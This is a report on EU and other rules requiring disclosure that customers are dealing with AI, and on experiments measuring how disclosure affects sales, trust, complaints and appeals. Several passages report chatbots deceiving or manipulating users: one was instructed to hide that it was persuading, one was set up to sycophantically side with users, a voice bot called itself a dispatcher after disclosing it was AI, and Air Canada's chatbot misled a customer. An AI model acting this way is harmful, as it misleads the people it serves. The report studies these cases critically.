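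This duty applies even when the software only assists a human. An employer must tell applicants about the AI whether a recruiter rejected them after looking at its ranking or no recruiter looked at them at all. The duty therefore protects more people than a rule limited to full automation. But as with Colorado's notice, an employer can stop using recruiters altogether without changing the notice.

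The Omnibus postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so Article 26(11) does not yet apply. Once it does, an organisation may combine the two notices. For example, an employer with an AI interviewer could tell applicants in one message that they are talking to AI and that it will be used in the decision. Article 50 does not change the separate data-protection rules on decisions made without human involvement.

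A shop's refund software is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the customer with the scratched lamp will still get no notice under the Act in December 2027.

Consumer law may fill part of another gap. If a whole service runs on AI, such as a subscription to a virtual coach, the Commission thinks the AI may be an essential characteristic that the company has to disclose before the customer signs up, even if it would be obvious later. On that view, a coaching company that replaced its human coaches with software would have to tell new customers. The rule would do less for existing subscribers, even though they are the ones whose service has changed, because it concerns information given before a contract.

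### A right to a person in online finance

Article 50(1) entitles people to be told they are dealing with AI but does not entitle them to speak to a human, so a customer who learns that a support chat is automated may still have nobody else to turn to. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reported that a Commission review of consumer law had found no general EU right to choose a human over a chatbot, and that it was uncertain whether the Commission would propose one.

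Financial services are an exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, now mostly online. If a company explains such a contract through a chatbot, an automated adviser or a similar tool, the consumer must be able to reach a person before signing, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, consumers have this right only in justified cases, such as when the contract comes up for renewal or they run into serious difficulties, and it must not put an undue burden on the company. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026.

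The person is there to make sure the consumer understands the contract. The directive's explanation of the right does not require that this person be able to change the offer, so the right gives consumers access to a human but not human review. Unlike AB 1609, the directive sets no 15-minute target, but it protects customers of small companies as well as large ones.

The directive also applies only where no more specific law does. Mortgages, investments and insurance have their own EU rules on explaining a contract to the customer, and these apply instead of the directive's rules on explanations. Consumer credit also has its own right to human intervention, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. Customers who want to know whether they can demand a person therefore first have to find out which law covers their product.

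The same directive contains a small decision notice. If software has set a customer's price individually, the company must say so before the customer is bound by the contract. Customers could not learn this from the offer, since each of them sees only one price.

### Banner blindness

Businesses did not object much to the basic notice. AFME suggested that a sentence like "You are interacting with an AI system" should be enough, and most of its criticism was about how far the guidelines go beyond that.

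AFME asked whether a bank's AI agent, which may deal with the same customer by email, chat, voice and app, has to identify itself once or every time. The July text partly answers this by setting a minimum of one notice per session. AFME also asked the Commission to delete a passage that seemed to require providers to explain what a system does and what it means for the user. The objection was reasonable, because the Act requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission kept a version of the passage, which a sensible regulator will probably read as banning only notices that consist entirely of technical jargon.

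The broader complaint is that people stop noticing labels they see constantly. CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) made this argument on behalf of technology companies eight months before the duty began. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which CCIA Europe and two other associations also signed, warned the Commission in July that blanket disclosure would cause information overload and habituation. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) asked for user-friendly rules in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly*.

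In its guidelines, the Commission also warns of "banner blindness" and asks providers to keep notices in proportion to the context and the audience. AFME wanted this passage deleted as well, because it left banks unsure whether they could use a banner at all, and national authorities might answer differently. Banks have reason to be unsure. A provider must remind customers during a long complaint, but not so often that they ignore the reminders, and the Commission doesn't say how often that is. The code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to comply covers AI-generated content but not chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, chatbot providers choose their own measures.

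But the fatigue argument is much stronger for content than for customer service. The joint statement was mainly about deep fakes, advertising and entertainment, where someone scrolling through a feed might pass dozens of labelled pictures in an hour. The same person may contact a help desk a few times a year, usually about something they care about, and one line at the top of the chat is unlikely to tire them. Neither the joint statement nor the Commission's paragraph on banner blindness includes data on how quickly people stop noticing such a line.

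Providers can also avoid much of the problem through design. The Commission recommends placing the notice near the box where the customer types, and suggests keeping a label visible where the context calls for it. Such a label doesn't interrupt anyone, and it is still there in the middle of a complaint, when a customer may first wonder who is answering.

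## What disclosure did to sales and trust in experiments

The trade associations that lobbied the European Commission warned that people would stop noticing AI labels. Companies that sell by phone have worried that customers will notice and buy less since a 2019 experiment, in which customers bought about 80% less from a chatbot that identified itself as one at the start of its calls. A fall in sales, trust or cooperation caused by the notice alone is called a disclosure penalty. Later experiments have mostly found smaller penalties, and some have found none.

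### The loan calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who were randomly assigned a human or chatbot caller. Leeuwis writes in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that the company operated online in Asia and that the customers were reliable borrowers who had paid 11 of their 12 monthly instalments. The caller offered to renew the loan on promotional terms that lasted 24 hours. The chatbot had a female voice and was trained on the company's own call-centre recordings, and 97% of customers did not realise they were talking to a machine.

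The best-performing fifth of the company's human agents called one of the six groups, and the worst-performing fifth called another. The same chatbot called the other four. It told one group it was a chatbot at the start of the call, another at the end of the conversation, and a third only after the customer had decided, and it never told the fourth.

The main results are relative, so it helps to turn them into buyers. Suppose the chatbot that never said what it was had sold a renewal to 100 of every 1,000 customers. The groups would then compare roughly like this:

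| Caller | Buyers per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|
| Best-performing staff | About 100 |
| Chatbot, no notice | 100 |
| Chatbot, notice after the customer's decision | Almost 100 |
| Chatbot, notice at the end of the conversation | Fewer than with notice after the decision |
| Worst-performing staff | About 25 |
| Chatbot, notice at the start | About 20 |

The chatbot with the early notice did no better than the company's weakest staff. If the true starting figure were 50 buyers, every number would halve, but that chatbot would still lose about four sales in five.

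Many of those sales were lost before the chatbot could make its offer, because more than 56% of customers hung up after the notice. In the example above, about 440 of the 1,000 customers would have stayed on the line. At the old rate they would have bought 44 renewals, but they bought about 20. Hang-ups would then account for about 56 of the 80 lost sales, and the other 24 would come from customers who listened but bought less than half as often. This rough split somewhat overstates the effect of hang-ups, because some customers must also have hung up on the chatbot that gave no notice.

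Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. But the calls were highly structured, and the same chatbot had matched the best staff. Luo and colleagues concluded that the negative effect of disclosure came from people's beliefs about machines, not from the chatbot's performance. In an interview for Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo said that customers working it out for themselves can have the same effect on sales, but the experiment tested only announcements.

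A late notice reduced sales much less. Leeuwis therefore advises marketers to tell customers after they have decided whether to buy, because sales then nearly match those of proficient staff. But a notice that late is of little use to the customer and would break the EU's rule.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Luo argued that chatbots benefit consumers because companies save on labour and can charge less. But the experiment counted loan renewals, which are not always good for the borrower. A customer who had nearly cleared a loan and turned down another, offered for only 24 hours, may have decided well, while one who hung up may have missed a cheap loan and paid more elsewhere. Both count as lost sales, so the 80% drop measures the company's loss but doesn't show whether customers gained or lost.

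### Truck drivers and a chatbot that says "uh"

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a similar test with 11,000 truck drivers. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers, describe a load and ask whether their truck is free. A person then contacts interested drivers to agree the price.

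Some drivers heard a plain chatbot, with or without a notice in its greeting. Others heard a chatbot that used interjections such as "mm-hmm", fillers such as "that, uh", or both, and one group heard interjections, fillers and the notice. The table converts the estimates in Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix*, which adjust for things like truck size and distance, into drivers per 1,000 called.

| Version of the chatbot | Responded | Showed interest in the load |
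|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, no notice | 850 | 354 |
| Plain voice, notice | 739 | 362 |
| Interjections, no notice | 906 | 455 |
| Fillers, no notice | 923 | 551 |
| Interjections and fillers, no notice | 923 | 487 |
| Interjections and fillers, notice | 868 | 504 |

The notice cut the response rate by about 11 percentage points, or 13% of the original rate, but made no measurable difference to how many drivers showed interest in the load. Among drivers who responded, interest was about 7.5 points higher with the notice. The most likely explanation is that the drivers who dropped out would mostly have refused the load anyway. If so, the platform lost very little, and the notice may have saved those drivers a little time.

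The voice mattered more than the notice. Adding only fillers, which made the chatbot hesitate like a person, raised the number of interested drivers by more than half. With this voice, the notice reduced responses by 55 drivers per 1,000, half the drop it caused with the plain voice.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the human touches made drivers trust the chatbot more, and found that drivers also told it more about themselves. The platform has since adopted the more human voice.

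In one sample call, the chatbot stumbles over its hello, identifies itself as AI customer service and, in its next turn, says it is the company's dispatcher. Each driver in the disclosure group heard an honest notice, then a job title that usually belongs to a person, in a voice designed to sound human. A company could comply with a disclosure rule and still design its calls so that people forget the notice.

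### Why one penalty was so much larger

The 80% figure is a fall in completed sales, while the 11% figure is a fall in the number of drivers who responded. A closer comparison is between the 56% of loan customers who hung up and the roughly 26% of drivers who did not respond to a plain chatbot that disclosed it was automated. The gap was wider by the end of the call, because loan sales fell sharply while drivers' interest in loads held steady.

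The difference in what people were asked to do probably explains much of this. A loan customer had to commit to a debt within a day, on the caller's word, and had reason to refuse if they thought a machine knew less and cared less. A driver only had to say that the truck was free. A person would settle the price later, so a driver who doubted the chatbot's competence lost nothing by saying yes.

Drivers also need loads to earn a living, and many were used to calls like these. In a sample of 1,000 drivers, 572 had received chatbot calls both before and after the platform changed the voice. Familiarity also seems to have mattered in the loan study, where the penalty was smaller among customers who had used AI before.

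The notices may also have differed in clarity. The drivers heard a Chinese phrase closer to "smart customer service" than to "I am a machine", and the appendix translates it as "AI customer service". Some drivers may have missed its meaning, especially since the dispatcher's title came right after it.

The age of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results than the publication dates suggest. The drivers' study came out in January 2026, but the platform had already adopted the new voice by December 2022, so both experiments used chatbots that are primitive by today's standards. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so any estimate of how much each contributes is a guess.

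### Sales agents that introduce themselves as AI

In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested much newer software, a sales chatbot called Javo that works by text rather than phone, on 100 live websites between May and September. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, the trial randomly assigned visitors to human sales staff, Javo, another AI model or no chat. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who engaged with the chat, 11.26% bought something or otherwise converted with Javo, compared with 11.20% with the staff. Javo's conversations cost 1.8% as much as the staff's.

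The trial's results call for caution, partly because Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. Every visitor assigned to Javo also got the AI notice, so there is no way to tell from the trial what Javo would have sold without it. The comparison with staff counts only visitors who engaged, so it would leave out anyone who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and closed the window. In the loan study, such early exits accounted for a large part of the penalty.

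The trial also had a broader measure, revenue per visitor, which included people who ignored the chat. Across the sites that took orders or bookings, it was 10% higher with Javo than with no chat. An AI agent that discloses what it is can therefore be worth having, at least compared with no chat. The trial also partly measured customers' interests by tracking returns, complaints and false claims about products, all of which stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance.

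Evidence on phone calls is thinner and less favorable to AI. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls that pressed late borrowers to repay, and found AI callers substantially less effective than people. Bringing in human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. A year later, however, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The study compared AI callers with human ones, not calls with and without disclosure, but it shows that a chatbot's success with loan renewals does not necessarily carry over to other calls.

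*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a newer voice agent that could compete with people on the routine parts of a sales call but lagged at complex persuasion. No published field trial seems to have told some customers, but not others, that they were talking to a current voice agent. The 80% figure did not come from such agents, though people will probably keep quoting it for them until someone runs that trial.

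### When people already know

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026) reports a test of the kind of notice that European law now requires. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI program that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout, both saying that AI was involved. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

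The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label, which is no real difference. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. This disclosure also made people judge the campaign's methods more harshly and support heavier penalties for the campaign.

The label probably changed nothing because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% or 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. In the loan study, by contrast, 97% of customers did not know the caller was a machine until it told them. A notice can only change the behaviour of people who didn't already know, or who had forgotten. If this explanation is right, a large disclosure penalty is a sign that the service had been passing for human, and a label is unlikely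 to do much harm to a company whose chatbot everyone recognises.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so people could not leave at once, as most of the loan customers did. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a notice affects the decision to engage. Their result is best read as applying to people who have already agreed to talk.

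In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same in private matters. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and set up the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust, how objective people thought the chatbot was, and whether they would use it again.

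Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust slightly. But the people who saw them were just as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make up with the other person.

This is a reason to be careful with experiments that measure only trust. A drop in trust on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean that people will act differently. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a notice was useless, since some people may like to know that a service is automated.

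### Trust in someone who admits using AI

The best-known evidence on trust comes from 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) on people who disclose that they have used AI in their work. Disclosure lowered trust in the person who made it, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026), and Schilke and Reimann traced this to legitimacy, roughly the sense that someone is doing their job properly. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that disclosure also lowered trust in organisations, and that the effect was smaller among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy.

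These experiments fit a staffed service better than a fully automated one, because the person who discloses is still there and answerable. For example, a refund clerk who tells a customer that software drafted a letter may lose some of the customer's trust, even after checking the letter carefully, while a clerk who approves drafts unread and says nothing loses none. That gives honest staff a reason to keep quiet. It is a better argument for a uniform rule than for silence, because no one looks worse than a competitor when everyone must disclose.

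Akpinar and colleagues review several experiments that changed only what people knew about the source of the material. Readers preferred AI-written answers until they learned who or what had written them. People rated AI-made advertisements above human-made ones, but the gap shrank after disclosure. Identical texts got much better ratings when labeled "Human" than when labeled "AI".

Akpinar and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 69 readers, most with doctorates, judged summaries of machine-learning papers. The readers were confident they could tell which summaries AI had written, but they could not do so reliably. Their beliefs about the author still affected their ratings. But they rated human summaries edited by AI above both purely human and purely AI ones, so they did not dislike all AI involvement.

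All these comparisons are between disclosing automation and hiding it without ever being caught. In practice secrets come out, as happened to CADA and Cursor. A company that stays silent avoids the penalty only until someone checks, and an experiment that never tells the uninformed group about the automation doesn't measure the damage from being found out.

### Short and detailed notices

News publishers have tried AI notices of very different lengths. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people short political and lifestyle articles from an invented news outlet. Some articles had no notice, and some had a single line saying, for example, that an AI tool had largely generated the text. Others had a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that a human editor had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

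Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice, which is surprising because it was also the one that promised human review. Perhaps a list of everything the AI did gives readers more to worry about than one vague sentence does. Even so, around two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed notice, and most of the others wanted the details available on request.

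Prajod and colleagues also gave readers tokens they could spend to see the source behind an article. Readers checked more often with the one-line notice than with none, and most often with the detailed one. This is arguably the more important result for a customer service desk, because a customer who doubts an automated reply enough to check it is using the notice as intended.

The study is small, and in interviews the readers said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, and less because of trust. The outlet was also invented, so it had no reputation to protect it. A bank with millions of customers might lose less trust than an unknown website by explaining its software, or it might lose more because it has more to lose.

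### Customers who would rather have a machine

Telling customers that a service is automated sometimes helps the seller. Roddel (2025) reports in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online* that shoppers buying products such as acne cream or diarrhoea medicine would rather deal with a chatbot than a person, even when they are alone at home. An online pharmacy that gives its chatbot a woman's name and photograph could lose these customers, because they would assume that a person was reading their questions. For them, a label saying the service is automated implies privacy, but they have that privacy only if no employee reads the chats later.

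Experience with AI may also reverse the penalty. Leeuwis reports that loan customers who already used AI apps bought more when the chatbot identified itself at the start. In their own summary, Luo and colleagues say only that experience reduces the penalty. Disclosing AI in advertising has also had both positive and negative effects, according to Lucau and colleagues. So the penalty depends on what people expect from a machine in a particular situation, and some expect it to be discreet or quick, or at least not to judge them.

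### Cooperation, and the people behind a chatbot

The strongest case that a notice can hurt the person who receives it comes from research on cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) studied how people cooperate with bots that do or do not disclose that they are bots. Tannenbaum summarises the result as a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency: people and bots do less well together when the people know. In a loan call the customer may gain by refusing, but in a cooperative task both sides lose if one holds back. A traveller rebooking a flight with an airline's chatbot is in a similar position, because answering curtly and withholding details may lead to a worse flight.

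Customers may also mistake a partly human service for a fully automated one. In many chatbots, employees handle some of the messages in the same chat window. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2024), in *More Than a Bot?*, tested what happens when a company discloses this, using a field experiment with real customers and a controlled online experiment. Customers who learned before or during the chat that people were involved began to write as they would to a person.

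This was because they cared what the employees would think of them. The same concern may have kept some loan customers on the line until they learned that hanging up would offend no one.

Because of the change in style, the chatbot could handle fewer messages by itself and had to pass more of them to employees. Software can answer "sofa delivery date" more easily than a message that begins with an apology and the story of moving house.

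This suggests that notices have a benefit the sales experiments could not detect. Customers who think a chatbot called "Emma" is a person will presumably write to it as they would to one. If the furniture retailer labelled Emma as a chatbot, their messages might become shorter and easier for the software to answer, and the retailer would need fewer staff to answer the rest.

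## Complaints and appeals when a machine provides the service

Telling customers that a service is automated may matter most after the service has made a mistake. Suppose a customer returns a €60 lamp with a scratched base, and the shop's refund software pays back only €18 because it wrongly blames the customer for a scratch that was there when the lamp arrived. To get the other €42, the customer has to notice that €18 is too little, decide that the shop is to blame, and complain. Then somebody at the shop has to look into the complaint and correct the refund.

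Underpaid customers can drop out at each of the four steps. If half of those remaining dropped out each time, only about 60 of 1,000 would get their money. Knowing that software set the refund may make customers more likely to continue at one step and less likely at another.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A customer sees only their own refund, so they can't compare it with what others received. Telling them that software set the amount gives them a reason to check it, much as AI labels led news readers to look up more sources.

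People may be more suspicious of some machine decisions than others. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people thought they were testing a new social media platform. Over two days, each saw a harassing comment that AI, other users or an unnamed source had moderated. They questioned the AI moderator more than the others, but only when the comment wasn't clearly harassment.

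If customers react the same way, the lamp's owner is more likely to question the software's judgement of the scratch than its finding that the lamp came back two days too late. But software can also get a date wrong, and a customer who trusts machines with simple facts may never check the date.

Customers can't detect some mistakes even when told that a service is automated. If software rates female job applicants below equally qualified men, each woman sees only her own rejection. An auditor or regulator has to compare many cases to find the pattern.

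### Anger at a chatbot called Jamie

Customers who notice a mistake are often angry by the time they contact the company. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied how such customers react to a chatbot that resembles a person. They started with 461,689 chats from a phone company in one European country. The company's chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a page listing its likes and dislikes.

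The researchers counted angry words in the chats and how often customers used the chatbot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. Angry customers who used the name more gave lower ratings, but there was no such link among customers who showed no anger. Only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and customers who used the name may have differed in other ways, so the researchers then ran experiments.

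In the experiments, participants imagined a problem with buying a camera before a trip. In the version meant to make them angry, the company had also kept them on hold and passed them from one employee to another. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and referred to itself as "I".

| Mood of the customer | What the researchers measured | Plain chatbot | "Jamie" |
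|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.16 | 3.44 (no clear difference) |
| Sad | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry, problem left open | Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Willingness to buy, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

When the chatbot solved the problem, angry people thought equally well of the company whether or not the chatbot was named Jamie. Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect to expectations. People expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot before the chat but rated the two about the same afterwards, so Jamie disappointed them more.

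In the last experiment, some people first read that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. These people expected no more of Jamie, the chatbot with a name and face, than of the plain chatbot, and the name and face no longer did harm.

Participants in the experiment on the company's reputation knew that Jamie was automated, so the name and face did harm even though no one was deceived. A furniture retailer that labels "Emma" as AI may therefore still annoy its angriest customers. The retailer would probably do better to also tell customers what Emma can't do, such as change a refund, and how to reach someone who can.

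### Whom people blame

*When chatbots cause trouble* seems to contradict Crolic and colleagues on human features. It compared failures by virtual agents and by people in restaurant bookings and medical appointments, in three experiments with 296, 169 and 176 participants. Customers avoided the brand more after a virtual agent failed them than after a person did, especially if the agent had no human features. The customers' mood may explain the difference, because Crolic and colleagues found that human features did harm only among angry people, and someone booking a table isn't usually angry at the start.

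In both sets of experiments, the company bore the consequences of the chatbot's failure. Companies have tried to avoid this. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which collects cases of people challenging AI systems, includes the case of a customer who sued Air Canada after its chatbot misled them. The airline denied responsibility, but the customer won compensation.

Discrimination is a harder test, because much of the anger at a biased person is about their motives. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had people read about a technology company that hired almost no women and whose first hiring stage consistently gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that an algorithm had.

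Among 770 people, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a specialist was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. The first 240 participants had shown no significant difference, so the researchers publicly registered their plan before recruiting more. The effect also appeared in five further studies, one with 1,503 people in Britain. The whole gap seemed to arise because people thought the specialist was more motivated by prejudice than the algorithm.

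Even before they knew of any discrimination, participants were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 points) than at one that used a specialist (11 points). Once they learned about the discrimination, the scores were 65 and 60, too close to tell apart. Other participants, who compared two companies that had both discriminated, blamed the one with the algorithm a little less.

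People's reactions also depended on who had built the algorithm. When they learned that the maker was a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as they were at a biased person. They were much less outraged when the maker was a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. A decision notice that says only "an automated system made this decision" therefore leaves out a fact that strongly affects how people react. Such a notice may even protect the company, because Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated.

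Knowing more about AI didn't close the gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged at the algorithm, though the link was weak.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a survey experiment by the research institute RAND, points the other way. It asked Americans about identical decisions on jobs and unemployment made by a person or by an algorithm. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly and thought it less fair, less transparent and more prone to error, but they saw no consistent difference in bias. The two results fit together if people mainly suspect humans of prejudice and machines of carelessness. If so, someone who received the wrong refund would be quicker to blame the software than someone who suspects discrimination.

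### Do people complain more, or less?

Blame helps the customer only if it leads to a complaint. In the RAND survey, people were slightly more willing to take legal action after a bad decision by an algorithm than after one by a person. But the news article *Sue an algorithm?* reports the opposite for rejected job applicants, with 24.6% willing to sue over an AI decision and 27.5% over a human one. The safest reading is that who made the decision had little effect on people's willingness to sue.

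Job seekers value the right to appeal a rejection. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two randomly varied descriptions of hiring systems. Offering a human re-review after a rejection made a system 16 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Having a human make the final decision made it 27 points more likely, about the same effect as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%.

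Applicants did not value an appeal more in systems that made more mistakes. The researchers take this as a sign that applicants partly value an appeal for its own sake, not only as a way to correct mistakes. But applicants weren't told how often a re-review changed the result, so they may have assumed that re-reviews worked less well in a poor system. Even the most accurate system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and the answers may be different for a system that rarely makes mistakes.

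A hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised trust in AI decisions about social benefits in surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). Benefit recipients remained opposed to such decisions and were more sceptical than non-recipients.

All of these studies measure what people think or say they would do. Saying you would appeal is easier than appealing, and many people never appealed when benefit systems in Michigan and Australia wrongly accused them.

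Few studies count real complaints, even among the newest work. *Chatbot or Human?*, a set of four studies, examines when consumers accept a chatbot handling their complaint, not whether a chatbot makes them more likely to complain. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) have a much larger record of behaviour, 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They examine how users behave after a removal, depending partly on who or what removed the post, but a user who stops posting has reacted very differently from one who appeals.

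A company could cheaply test whether disclosing automation changes the number of complaints. It could add a sentence about automation to a random half of its refund letters and compare the complaints from each half. No published experiment seems to have done this. The experiments on the disclosure penalty measured sales, trust and cooperation instead.

### When the person who answers has a name

The evidence is much better for the last step, how well companies handle complaints, though it concerns human staff. *Two-Sided Impacts of Service Provider's Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on an online complaints platform, involving 75,041 customers and 1,280 employees of 672 companies.

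Employees answered more complaints, and answered them faster, when they knew customers could see who they were. Customers who could see the employee's identity were more satisfied and trusted the service more. The researchers attribute these effects to employees losing their anonymity and feeling personally responsible. Naming employees helped most when they were inexperienced, had many colleagues or had more freedom in handling complaints.

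But customers also learn things from a name that have nothing to do with the complaint, such as the employee's ethnicity. In the second experiment, with 2,710 customers in Turkey, customers were more satisfied when they could tell that the employee belonged to the ethnic majority. Customers from a minority were even less satisfied with employees from their own group. According to a summary by Temple University's Translational Research Center, companies need to deal with such biases when they decide how much to disclose.

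Naming the software in a fully automated service "Emma" may reassure customers the way an employee's name does. But unlike an employee's name, it doesn't speed up the service, because it gives no one at the company a reason to try harder.

Responsibility is also harder to assign in an automated service. In the experiment, gains were largest in big teams, where an unnamed employee can most easily leave a difficult complaint to someone else. When refund software makes a mistake, the shop can blame the software company, which can blame the settings the shop chose, and no individual is named as responsible for the refund.

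One remedy would be to name the manager responsible for the refund software. That manager might choose its settings more carefully and watch for mistakes, although someone answerable for 100,000 refunds can't feel as responsible for each one as the clerk who wrote the letter. Naming the employee who handles the appeal would be closer to what Chung and colleagues tested, but it would bring back the risk of ethnic bias, which a chatbot clearly labelled as a machine avoids. Giving a job title and staff number instead might keep some of the benefit without revealing anyone's background, but the experiment did not test them separately from names.

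### What online platforms must tell their users

The largest body of real appeals comes from social media and other online platforms, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to accept appeals and report on them. The strictest rules apply to services that 10% of the EU's population use every month. These include Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

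Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a user its reasons when it removes the user's post, makes the post harder to find or suspends the account. The platform must also say whether it used automated means to make the decision and whether software found the post.

The notice applies to one decision, but the DSA also creates a public record that can show change over time. Online platforms send their reasons for each decision to an EU database and mark the decision as fully, partly or not automated. If a platform stopped having people check its removals, anyone following the database could see the fully automated share rise. No other rule described so far would make such a change visible to the public.

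The database relies on platforms to classify their own decisions. An "automated share" may count every post that software found, or only those that software judged without a person. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, researchers can check whether platforms' own reports match the database now that the Commission has introduced a common format for those reports.

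Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain for free. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them. So a user whose post was removed by software can get a human involved, but only by complaining.

This would be human review if a person really considered each complaint, but "supervision" could mean less than that. Platforms could probably afford to do it properly. The largest ones decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. At 72 seconds each, the time the overworked refund clerk had for each draft, that would take about 900,000 hours, or roughly a thousand full-time employees working for six months. Harder cases, such as a joke in another language that might be hate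 speech, would need more time.

### How often platforms change their minds

Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when the large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, wholly or in part, in 39.1% of complaints. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of those complaints, and all the platforms report their own numbers.

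Users who are still unhappy can go to an outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 were eligible, according to Courthouse News. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up.

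The EU Appeals Center's caseload is growing quickly. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). It reviewed more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left online, and found that the content broke the platforms' rules in 86% of them. The disputes it receives are still a tiny fraction of the complaints that platforms decide themselves.

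### Why reversals don't measure error

The 39% reversal rate covers only decisions that somebody challenged, so it doesn't show what share of all platform decisions were wrong.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed by mistake | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Removals reversed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
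| Reversal rate | 50% | 10% |
| Real error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Mistakes corrected | 20% | 2.5% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its reversal rate is only a fifth as high. This is because the users it wrongs rarely appeal, many of the appeals it receives have no merit, and its reviewers miss half of the mistakes that reach them. A journalist who saw only the reversal rates would wrongly conclude that Platform B makes fewer mistakes.

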